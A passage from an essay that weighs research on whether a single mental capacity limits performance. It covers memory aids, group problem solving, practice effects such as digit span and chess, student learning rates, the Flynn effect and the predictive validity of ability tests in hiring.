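As Ball and colleagues acknowledge, scores near 100% leave little room for any correlation. The reminders may have made the task too easy to show differences between people. The researchers also excluded ten students who averaged under 70% with reminders, because such low scores probably meant they hadn't followed the instructions. Some of them may instead have used the reminders badly.

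A task with more room for error gave a different result. *Offloading items from memory* (Morrison and Richmond, 2020) tested 114 students, who heard lists of two to ten letters, at about one letter per second, and repeated them in order. Being able to write the letters down helped with lists of six or more. But students with low working memory capacity gained no more from it than the others, and they didn't choose to write more often. Students also made mistakes on lists they had written down. In an earlier study with the same task, about two-thirds of such mistakes came from writing the letters down wrongly or incompletely.

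Richmond, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, gave both tasks to the same 208 students, first without aids, then with compulsory aids, and finally with a choice of whether to use them. They compared the third of students with the highest working memory capacity to the third with the lowest. Compulsory aids narrowed the gap between these groups in both tasks at most levels of difficulty. The main exception was the longest lists, of eight letters, where aids helped everyone but the stronger group kept a clear lead. When students could choose whether to write the letters down, the gap on the letter task narrowed significantly at only one of the four lengths.

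These results probably overstate how much the aids help. Richmond and colleagues tested 363 students and excluded 155 under rules they had set in advance. One rule removed 23 students who did worse with aids than without them. Those students may have been careless, but they may also have found the aids hard to use, and that kind of difference between people matters to whether aids can replace capacity.

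Studies may conflict partly because people sometimes use aids when they don't need them. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, found that students who had practised on long lists wrote more letters down, especially on short lists where they hardly needed to. Students with poorer short-term memory also wrote letters down more often for lists of intermediate length, but not for the shortest lists, which almost anyone can remember, or the longest, which almost nobody can. An average over all lengths can therefore hide the effect of memory.

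Writing also uses some working memory, because a person has to hold the newest letters in mind while writing down the earlier ones. That may be why the gap remained on the longest lists.

All of these tasks mainly require remembering, which is the part of thinking that notes can best replace. The evidence supports Deutsch on storage, at least for short lists and simple reminders. It gives no reason to think that notes help much when the difficulty is finding a way to divide the problem. A matrix problem is already on paper, with every figure in view, and people still differ greatly in whether they can solve it.

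### Many ordinary solvers

Other people can supply more than storage. In taylor.town's *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon*, a blogger asks how many crows, or average people, it would take to equal the mathematician Andrew Wiles. In 1994 Wiles produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated mathematicians since 1637. Crowpower is a joke unit modelled on horsepower. The blogger lists four common answers:

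- The question makes no sense, because intelligence isn't a single dimension.
- An average person could do it but would need longer, so a hundred might match Wiles's speed.
- An average person's memory is too small, so a hundred might hold the proof between them.
- An average person lacks some mental machinery that Wiles has, so no number would be enough.

Deutsch's position is closest to the second answer, and a strict threshold implies the fourth. The gradual curves of item response theory give a numerical answer. The table uses the earlier slope of 1.3 per standard deviation of IQ to show how many people with an IQ of 100 must each try a problem alone for the chance of at least one success to equal that of one person with an IQ of 145.

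| Difficulty of the problem | Chance at IQ 100 | Chance at IQ 145 | People with IQ 100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 115 | 21% | 93% | about 11 |
| IQ 130 | 7% | 79% | about 22 |
| IQ 145 | 2% | 50% | about 35 |
| IQ 160 | 0.5% | 21% | about 44 |

The number never rises above about 49 (e^3.9), however hard the problem is. But the calculation assumes that the group recognises the right answer when one member finds it.

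That assumption matters far more on a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each with a difficulty of IQ 115, and all ten must be right. A person with an IQ of 145 completes it 49% of the time. Eleven people with an IQ of 100 complete it 48% of the time if they compare answers after every step and always recognize a correct answer when one of them has it. If they each work alone to the end, it takes about 3.3 million of them to have a 49% chance that at least one completes the task.

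Even a group that recognises good answers can't always divide the work. The blogger points out that some steps in a proof can't begin until someone has finished earlier ones, and that a crowd succeeds only if it can get through the hardest sequence. Communication also takes time. The essay uses Neil Gunther's formula for how computer systems speed up as they grow:

output of *N* workers = *N* / (1 + *s*(*N* − 1) + *kN*(*N* − 1))

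Here *s* measures how much workers have to wait for each other, and *k* measures the effort of keeping every pair in touch. With *s* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.001, 31 people do the work of about nine, and 100 do the work of about six. Even if communication took no effort (*k* = 0), no group could do the work of more than 20.

In experiments, groups generally do better than individuals on decision-making tasks, but the benefit is smaller than their size suggests. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* also found that strong synergy, in which a group outperforms even its best member, is hard to achieve. A group that only matches its best member cannot replace someone much more able than everyone in it.

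Whether members can recognise a good answer also seems to matter in practice. *The more the merrier?* describes a study in which large groups were not necessarily preferable for complex strategic problems whose right answers were hard to demonstrate to others. It attributes other group failures to members leaving the work to the rest, pressure to agree, and coordination becoming harder as groups grow.

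*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested two ways of organising a group to solve a problem. In one, people worked separately and the best solution was chosen at the end. In the other, people took turns improving the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

Groups can do better on complex tasks when fewer of their members are connected, according to earlier studies summarised in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*. A likely reason is that people who see each other's early answers copy them and stop looking for alternatives.

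The toy model gives a similar prediction. With a threshold of four approaches, two people who each know a different set of three can pass it together if they share their ideas at every step. A group whose members all know the same three approaches can't, even if it has a hundred people.

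## What practice and knowledge add

Unlike reminders and helpers, practice changes a person's own abilities. Critics of the capacity model object that one number per person leaves out everything people learn. For example, Steve Faloon, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, learned with practice to repeat lists of digits about ten times as long as most people can manage.

### From seven digits to 79

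In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson describes Faloon as about as typical an undergraduate as he could have found. Ericsson and his colleague William Chase read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one shorter. Faloon started at seven digits, which is normal. Chase and Ericsson reported in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (1979) that he had reached 70 after slightly more than 200 hours of practice over 18 months. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which they wrote with Faloon, gives 79 digits after more than 230 hours.

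Faloon was a keen long-distance runner who heard the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he turned it into an age or a date, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man, and 1946 became the year after the Second World War ended. Each group of three or four digits then took up one place in memory, because he already knew what it meant.

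Grouping alone can't explain how Faloon recalled 79 digits. Someone who can hold seven items and turns every four digits into one item should recall at most 28. Faloon stalled at about 18, when he couldn't keep more than three or four groups in order. He got past this by combining the groups into larger ones, and when he stalled again he added another level. He had also begun to store the digits in long-term memory. At the end of an hour's session he could recall about 80% of all the digits he had heard, up from almost none at the start of the project.

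Two other volunteers show how much the method matters. One, also a runner, learned Faloon's system from the psychologists and after about 75 hours was ahead of where Faloon had been at that stage. The other invented her own system of dates and times, in which 9365342 was 3:42 in the afternoon of 3 September 1965. She never planned in advance how to arrange her groups, and her progress stopped at about 18 digits, or four groups.

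After three months of practice, Chase and Ericsson switched Faloon from digits to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants. They concluded that practice had not enlarged his short-term memory, which they thought could reliably hold only three or four units. All of his improvement came from knowledge about digits. This resembles working memory training, in which people improve greatly at the task they practise and little at anything else.

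The result partly fits the capacity model, since a basic limit apparently stayed fixed through 200 hours of effort. But Faloon's score on a standard mental test still rose tenfold, and because some IQ batteries include repeating digits, his IQ would have risen too. Suppose a battery has ten tests, each with a loading of 0.6 on *g*, and caps every score at three standard deviations above average. A person who trained on one test until they went from an average score to the cap would gain 3/√(10 + 90 × 0.36), or 0.46 standard deviations. That is about 7 IQ points for a skill that doesn't extend to letters. Hardly anyone practises a test for 200 hours, so practice inflates ordinary IQ scores much less, but the example shows that a score can rise without any change in capacity.

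### Chess positions

Chess players show the same effect after years of ordinary play. In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do but start with better ones. Masters could also rebuild an unfamiliar position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then placed pieces on an empty board from memory. The table gives the average number of pieces in the right place after one look:

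| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 |

Chase and Simon also took real positions and scattered the pieces at random. On these boards skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore didn't come from a generally better memory. In later experiments, strong players kept a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turned up by chance.

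In a further test with nine quieter positions, the master got 81% of the pieces right, compared with 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, but he did almost as well on the five he didn't know (79%, against 83% on the four he recognised), so he wasn't relying on recall of whole games. He seems to have remembered patterns of a few pieces, such as a group of pawns in a familiar formation. Psychologists call these patterns chunks, and usually estimate that a master knows about 50,000 of them.

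### Demand that differs between people

Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master remembers 20 or more pieces but has room for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. A real position with 25 pieces then takes up five or six places in the master's memory, but 25 in the memory of a beginner who sees every piece separately. On a random board it takes up about 25 for both. In general:

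demand for a person = number of items / average size of the chunks that person recognises

Practice can lower a task's demand for one person but not for another, so demand depends on what a person knows as well as on the method they find.

Practice can also reverse which of two people does better. Suppose Carla can hold three chunks in memory and David can hold five. On unfamiliar material, where each chunk is a single item, Carla holds three items and David holds five. If Carla has practised and sees the items in groups of four, she holds 12 and David still holds five. Ranking people by capacity alone would put David first on both tasks.

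If David practises until he knows the same chunks, he holds 20 items to Carla's 12. The gap between them, which was two items before either had practised, is now eight. On this account, capacity matters at least as much among experts as among beginners. But Faloon's method suggests that once a person stores material in long-term memory, the small number of places in short-term memory may stop mattering, and people with different capacities should reach similar levels.

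### Capacity among the skilled

Ericsson held the second view. He thought that the structures people acquire through practice gradually take over from general ability, so that IQ predicts performance among beginners but not among experts. In a 2007 article, he and two co-authors wrote that IQ did not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music, sport and medicine.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning and at almost the same level with knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. The correlation is clearly above zero, but ability accounts for only about 6% of the variance in chess skill. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 among children and teenagers and 0.11 among adults. It was also 0.32 among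 unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones.

These figures don't clearly support Ericsson, because the weaker link could come from age rather than expertise. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) point out in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that the skilled samples were mostly adults and the less skilled ones mostly young. They also searched about 1,300 articles on games, music, sport, science, medicine and aviation for tests of Ericsson's idea. Only three of the 15 relevant studies they found gave it any support.

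Studies of chess players also include few people with below-average IQs. In the five studies that reported full IQs, the players averaged 120.5 with a standard deviation of 14.8. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of the players were below 100, compared with half of the population. People with higher scores seem to be more attracted to chess, and some of those who struggle with it probably give up. A correlation among the people who remain can't show whether someone with an IQ of 80 could have become a strong player.

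Practice predicts chess skill better than intelligence does, though it also leaves much unexplained. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies with estimates of how much people practised. Practice accounted for 24% of the variance in performance at games, 23% in music, 20% in sport, 5% in education and 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that 87 of the 88 studies had not measured the right kind of practice. A later analysis by his side used 14 of them and found that practice accounted for 61% of the variance after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that this correction assumed people's reports of their practice are unusually unreliable. With the reliability that Ericsson had previously cited, the figure falls to about 46%.

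Two studies measured practice and ability in the same people. In 2010 Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, playing a piece they had not seen before. Practice explained nearly half of the variance in their performance. Working memory capacity explained about 7% more, and it helped pianists with thousands of hours of practice as much as it helped those with less. In 2019 Nemanja Vaci and colleagues followed chess players through their careers. With equal practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age.

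The chess result fits the multiplying account better than Ericsson's, and the piano result fits a constant advantage. Neither result fits the idea that experts escape their limits altogether. Experts do seem to escape them in narrow memory tasks like Faloon's, where a person can prepare a place for every item in advance, but a pianist reading a new page has to deal with whatever comes next.

### Whether abler people learn faster

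Defenders of the capacity model usually reply that skill is compatible with it, because capacity determines how fast people acquire skills and how far they can develop them. If so, people should differ in learning speed, and those with high test scores should learn faster.

Ken Koedinger and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon set out to study fast learners and found few. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023) draws on 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, who ranged from primary school to university and were using tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. Koedinger's team broke each subject into small skills and fitted an item response model with practice added:

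log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Both the starting level and the learning rate could differ between students and between skills. A typical student got about 65% right at first and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile of starting level needed about 13 attempts, and those at the 75th needed about four. The gap was much smaller for learning rate, where students at the 25th percentile needed eight attempts and those at the 75th needed seven.

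In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger concludes that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. His team expects that anyone with good conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus. This contradicts the view that a single mental capacity sets how difficult a task a person can complete.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali confirmed it with more than 15,000 students who used a mathematics tutor made by the researchers' company (*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*). *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry courses, found that students with weaker preparation started lower but improved at nearly the same rate as the others. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues found the pattern among 7,161 users of their company's study app,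 in which AI writes the exercises (*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, 2026).

The strongest criticism is that the starting level reflects more than prior knowledge. Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, notes that students have usually read a text or heard a lecture before their first attempt. He imagines one student who understands the explanation at once, starts at 75% and needs three or four questions to reach 80%. Another student only half understands it, starts at 55% and needs 13. Their gains per question are almost identical (0.08 and 0.09 in log-odds), so the model gives them the same learning rate. Yet most people would say the first student learned faster, and the model counts that difference as prior knowledge.

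Skycak, who has taught mathematics to unusually advanced children, describes a boy who prepared for an American calculus exam with about 400 problems and got the top grade. Skycak's class did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The boy is a single case, and Skycak had already mentored him for three years, so the comparison shows only that students can differ this much in how much practice they need.

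In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 26 of the 27 original datasets and reproduced the result. They then asked whether it depended on which attempts the model used. Some students had made a handful of attempts at a skill and others hundreds, and the model fits one straight line to each student's attempts. People usually improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a line through hundreds of attempts is flatter than a line through the first few. Many tutoring programs also move students on once they succeed, so the quickest learners have the fewest recorded attempts.

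When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the differences in starting level hardly changed. The spread in learning rates more than doubled in a typical dataset, with a median increase of 118%, and the average rate rose as well. The typical figures can be turned into a rough comparison of two students who both start at 65%, one of them a standard deviation slower than average and the other a standard deviation faster:

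| Attempts included | Average learning rate | Slower student reaches 80% after | Faster student reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.088 | 12 attempts | 7 attempts |
| First ten | 0.126 | 11 attempts | 4 attempts |

Even the original analysis allowed for noticeable differences, and the revised one suggests that a fairly quick student learns two and a half times as fast as a fairly slow one. Lee and colleagues claim only that the estimate depends heavily on a choice the original analysis didn't examine, not that the revised estimate is correct.

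The study app avoids one of these problems, because its choice of exercises barely depends on how well a student is doing. But it recorded only about 51 attempts per student. With so little data, this kind of model pulls each student's estimated rate towards the average, which makes students look more alike than they are.

On the capacity model, part of the difficulty of a subject is dividing it into small skills. The tutoring programs do this for students and teach each skill separately. In Duncan's matrix experiments, dividing the problems into parts also removed most of the errors that adults with low fluid intelligence made. Students who make similar progress on skills that someone else has separated may still differ in whether they could have learned the subject from a textbook or can combine the skills in a new proof.

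Studies that teach people a whole skill from the beginning find larger differences between learners, and links between learning and test scores. In an experiment that Hambrick and colleagues describe, people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece, and general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast they learned. Meinz, Hambrick and colleagues (2023), in *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition*, taught 79 beginners a seven-step method for solving a Rubik's Cube. Those with higher fluid intelligence became more efficient and accurate, but working memory capacity made no difference. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, 36 people took an online Python course, and the fastest moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Learning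 speed correlated at 0.66 with fluid reasoning, although with so few people the true value could be between about 0.4 and 0.8.

But not every kind of learning varies like this. In *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, participants picked up sequences of movements through repetition, without trying to learn them. Everyone improved, and nobody was consistently better at this kind of learning, although participants did show stable differences in speed and working memory on the same task.

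This suggests a way to reconcile the findings. People may differ a lot in how much they learn from an explanation, which requires them to hold several new ideas in mind and relate them, but much less in how fast they improve with repetition. Koedinger's starting levels would then reflect much of the effect of capacity, and his learning rates little of it. Researchers could check this by testing students before the lecture as well as after it.

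### How far capacity takes people

The claim that capacity sets how far a person can go partly follows from the claim that it sets how fast they learn, because lives are short. Among 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, the players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before reaching that level. At three hours a day, that is under three years for the quickest and more than 21 for the slowest. A person who needs 21 years will usually stop before then, and an observer would mistake their slow learning for a limit on what they could achieve.

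Intelligence predicts chess skill too weakly for capacity to explain most of that range. Some of it must be error, since people were recalling decades of practice. Starting age seems to matter too. Among players who took up chess by age 12, 24% reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later, though keen and able children may also start sooner.

Practice and ability are also hard to separate, because people tend to practise what comes easily to them. In a large twin study, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much time people spent practising music. An advocate of the capacity model could argue from this that practice is partly a sign of ability. But the inherited part might equally be an interest in music, in which case capacity would play no role.

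There is fairly good evidence that capacity affects how fast people learn complicated new things, but only thin evidence that it limits what they can eventually learn to do. To find such a limit, researchers would have to give people of different abilities thousands of hours of the same practice and wait until they had all stopped improving. The closest evidence is Vaci's finding that more intelligent chess players reach higher peaks, but it covers only people who chose to play and kept going.

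### Whether IQ measures something learned

Some of a person's IQ score may be the result of learning, but all of this assumes that the score shows the capacity they bring to learning.

A reasoning test partly measures learning that takes place during the test. The puzzles in a matrix test share many of their rules, so a person who notices a rule early can use it later. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* describes a statistical method that separates this improvement from the part of the score that stays constant. The improvement predicted students' results in mathematics and language better than the constant part did. This supports defenders of the single-capacity view, because it means that a test of fluid intelligence is partly a direct measure of how quickly someone learns.

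Schooling is a greater difficulty for the single-capacity view. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, to estimate how an extra year of education affects IQ. Children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, which would inflate the effect in a simple comparison, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies designed to avoid this bias. Some compared people who had scored the same when younger, some used changes in the law that raised the school-leaving age, and others compared children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off date. An extra year raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the kind of study. Nobody knows whether the gains from several years add up in full. If they did, two people of equal capacity whose schooling differed by four years would differ by 4 to 20 points.

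An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary used the scores of about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at 70. The data fitted better with education improving particular skills than with it raising *g*. This makes it less likely that school raises capacity itself, which would leave IQ a fair measure of it.

Scores have also risen across generations. In the 1980s, the New Zealand researcher James Flynn showed that people in many countries did better than earlier generations on the same tests, by about three IQ points per decade. Reported averages don't show the rise because test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. Over seventy years the rise comes to 21 points, so a person with an average score at the start would get about 79 by the later standard. At the rate of 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute,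 the average brain's effective compute would have to have grown to 2.6 times its earlier level in two or three generations.

The pattern of the gains shows that most of them can't be a rise in *g*. If *g* alone had risen, scores on every test would have risen in proportion to the test's *g* loading. But in Flynn's figures for American children on the Wechsler tests from 1947 to 2002, scores on saying what two things have in common, such as a dog and a rabbit, rose by about 24 points. Vocabulary rose by about 4, and arithmetic and general information by about 2 each, although all four tests have substantial loadings.

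Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied a formal version of this check to five datasets in 2004. They tested whether two people with the same underlying abilities, born in different generations, would be expected to get the same score on each part of a test. The expected scores differed, so a given IQ doesn't mean the same thing in both generations. One explanation, which Flynn favoured, is that schools and modern work taught people to sort things into abstract categories, a habit older generations had less use for. A farmer's child in 1947 might say that dogs are for hunting rabbits, a sensible answer that scores badly.

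Comparisons within one generation are safer, because most people of the same age have had similar schools, books and puzzles. They become less safe as people's schooling diverges. If someone who left school at 14 and a university graduate get the same score, their scores reflect different mixtures of capacity and teaching, and it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

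## Minimum ability for everyday tasks and jobs

If the capacity model is right, everyday tasks and jobs should have minimum levels of ability below which people fail. IQ scores alone can't show whether such minimums exist, because they only rank people against one another, and the puzzles in reasoning tests are unlike what most people do at home or at work. Researchers have instead looked for minimums in surveys of everyday skills, in workers' performance and in the test scores of people in different occupations.

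### Everyday tasks on one scale

In the National Adult Literacy Survey of 1992, the US government gave a large sample of adults everyday materials, such as forms, maps and news articles, and asked them to find, calculate or explain something. Statisticians used item response theory to put people and tasks on one scale, which they divided into five levels. A person's level is roughly the highest at which they get 80% of the tasks right.

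| Level | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the entries on a bank deposit slip |
| 2 | Find the difference in price between two show tickets |
| 3 | Write a short letter explaining an error on a bill |
| 4 | Use a pamphlet to calculate a couple's yearly benefit payment |
| 5 | Work out the cost of carpeting a room |

According to Gottfredson, the same features raised a task's level whether it involved prose, documents, sums or health information:

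- more pieces of information to combine
- more abstract concepts
- inferences that go further beyond the text
- more irrelevant information
- having to choose the right arithmetic operation as well as carry it out

Word length, sentence length and topic made no difference. A task's level therefore depended on its complexity, in the sense used earlier, and hardly at all on how hard the text was to read.

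Adults at the lowest two levels make errors on 50% to 90% of tasks at levels 3 to 5. That sounds like a threshold, but a smooth curve gives almost the same figures. Suppose a person gets 80% of level 2 tasks right and 50% of level 3 tasks. In log-odds, that is a fall from 1.39 to 0. If every level lowers the log-odds by the same amount, the person's results compare with a strict threshold as follows:

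| Task level | Correct on a smooth curve | Correct with a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 6% | 0% |

On the smooth curve, error rates at levels 3 to 5 run from 50% to 94%. With a strict threshold, a person at level 2 would fail every task above that level. The survey therefore fits a steep gradient much better than a cut-off. *Why g matters* (Gottfredson, 1997) also describes a gradient in its abstract, where the same data show that higher ability improves people's odds of dealing with banking, timetables and forms.

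Literacy scores also depend on schooling and on knowing the language. Gottfredson treats the surveys as a close substitute for an IQ test among native speakers, but this needs care because their schooling differs. For example, she reports that 93% of people aged 80 and above could function no higher than level 2. Some of that is decline in old age, but that generation had also spent fewer years at school.

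### Tasks that allow few errors

Gottfredson's main example of a demanding everyday task is managing diabetes. Many patients have to adjust their insulin before each meal according to the carbohydrate in the food, their current blood glucose and how active they expect to be. A mistake can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose. She puts critical self-care tasks for chronic diseases at levels 3 to 5 and notes that patients do them with little training or supervision.

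An 80% success rate is good enough for a survey but not for insulin doses. If errors are independent, a patient who takes three doses a day and gets each one right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of a day without errors and about a 1% chance of a week without errors. A patient who gets each dose right 99% of the time has an 81% chance of a week without errors. On an item with the slope of 1.3 used earlier, raising the chance of success from 80% to 99% takes 37 more IQ points. The minimum ability for the same task therefore depends heavily on how many errors are acceptable.

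Gottfredson has worked with diabetes educators on reducing a regimen to the tasks that matter most for a given patient. This approach assumes that a task's designer can make it less demanding, as Duncan's team did by splitting up matrix problems.

### What makes a job complex

Gottfredson also studied jobs directly. She took ratings of what occupations require and factor-analysed the occupations instead of the workers. The main factor was the overall complexity of the work. The loadings show which requirements go with it:

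| Requirement of the job | Loading on complexity |
|---|---|
| Compiling information | 0.90 |
| Combining information | 0.88 |
| Self-direction | 0.88 |
| Analysing information | 0.83 |
| Lack of supervision | 0.73 |
| Transcribing information | 0.51 |
| Remembering information | 0.40 |
| Recognising information | 0.36 |
| Repetitive activities | −0.49 |

The order resembles that of mental tests ranked by their *g* loadings. Gottfredson goes further and calls the loadings on complexity essentially *g* loadings. The analysis can't establish that on its own, because it contains no workers' test scores. It shows that jobs that require compiling information also tend to require analysis and independent judgement. Whether they also require more *g* depends on how test scores relate to performance in those jobs.

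Jobs also change to suit the people who do them. Gottfredson argues that when more able people enter an occupation, they take on harder tasks and easier ones move to other jobs. *g, Jobs, and Life*, another of her papers, adds that people often choose or are given different tasks to avoid revealing differences in competence. If so, how demanding a job appears depends partly on who is doing it.

### Test scores and performance at work

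Psychologists measure how well a test predicts performance by the correlation between the two, which they call the test's validity. The classic finding, by John Hunter and Ronda Hunter in 1984, is that validity rises with the complexity of the job. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to 467 technical reports on the same US government test battery and found the same pattern with slightly lower figures:

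| Complexity of the job | Hunter and Hunter | Salgado and Moscoso |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Low | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The capacity model explains this easily. Nearly everyone has enough capacity for a simple job, so extra capacity makes little difference. But a strict threshold doesn't always produce a rising correlation, as the earlier example with problems of one to six rules showed.

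The result also depends on how researchers measure performance. For jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso put the validity at 0.55 for work samples, 0.44 for supervisors' ratings and 0.37 for records of output. Work samples, in which people carry out part of the job under test conditions, are the most relevant to a claim about capacity because they test what people can do, whereas output reflects what they usually do. Even the work-sample figure leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. In 1998 Andrew Vinchur and colleagues found a much wider gap between measures for salespeople, whose test scores correlated at 0.40 with their supervisors' ratings but at only 0.04 with their sales.

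### The dispute over corrections

For two decades the standard estimate of validity was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The correlation in the data was much lower, at 0.28, and two corrections raised it:

- Supervisors disagree about the same worker, so ratings contain error. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, and 0.28/√0.60 is 0.36.
- Employers tend to turn down weaker applicants, so scores vary less among workers than among applicants, which lowers the correlation. The correction for this restriction of range raised 0.36 by 42%, to 0.51.

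Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the first correction and rejected the second. Most of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen by other means. Hunter's correction implied that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among workers. That would require the employers' selection method to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between an ability test and another common selection method was about 0.50. If an employer hires the top half of applicants using an interview that correlates with the test at 0.50, the spread of test scores shrinks by only about 8%, which would justify raising the correlation between test scores and job performance by 9%.

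Without the second correction, and with other collections of studies added, their estimate of the validity of ability tests for jobs in general was 0.31. Structured interviews, at 0.42, replaced ability tests as the best predictor. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later noted that the top measures on the new list were specific to individual jobs, such as job knowledge tests (0.40) and work samples (0.33). The validity of ability tests also varied a good deal between settings, and was probably below 0.13 in about a tenth of them.

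Critics replied quickly. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the reasoning and described settings in which the restriction would be large. Sackett's side answered that such settings were unusual, and that it had no objection to correcting for restriction when the necessary information was available. Other critics pointed out that the manual for the government battery gives the spread of scores in each sample, so Hunter had measured the restriction by comparing the samples with the whole workforce. They added that the range also narrows after hiring, because employers dismiss some of the weakest workers and promote some of the strongest. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objected that the new estimate involved too many subjective decisions. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of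 general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, traced the dispute to earlier arguments over the same battery. In 2025, several of these critics together wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, which supports the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

The critics have a good point about the manual, since data on the actual spread of scores are better than an argument about how large it should be. But the whole workforce is too broad a comparison group, because people don't apply for jobs at random. Salgado and Moscoso estimated that workers' scores varied 77% as much as applicants' scores. Hunter's figure was 67%, and the interview example implies 92%. Salgado and Moscoso's intermediate estimates of validity seem the most defensible for the older data.

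Newer data give lower values still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 workers, and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, reported a sharper fall across four waves of data. At the extremes, test scores once accounted for 42.3% of the variance in performance (a correlation of 0.65) and now account for 2.6% (a correlation of 0.16). They attribute the drop to rising education. Employers now use degrees to filter applicants, so the people who apply for a given job are more alike in ability than they used to be.

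The table shows what the estimates mean for the weakest fifth of scorers, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve:

| Estimate | Validity | Lowest-scoring fifth who do better than the average worker |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 33% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 38% |

Even the highest estimate is hard to reconcile with a strict minimum inside the range of people who apply, but none of the estimates rules out a minimum below that range. If people who lack the capacity for a job rarely apply or get hired, the remaining workers will differ mainly in other ways, and test scores will predict little. The correction for range restriction can't recover the missing information, because it assumes that the relationship stays linear among people whom nobody observed doing the job, and a threshold would make it nonlinear.

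The advantage of people with higher test scores doesn't seem to shrink with experience. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, found that test scores predicted job performance about equally well at different levels of experience. This is further evidence against Ericsson's idea that ability matters only among beginners.

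### Whether occupations have minimum scores

The average test score in an occupation has a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with the occupation's prestige. For individual workers the correlation is lower, at 0.65 in one large American study. Workers in jobs of equal prestige therefore still vary widely in their scores, with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.65²), or about 11 IQ points.

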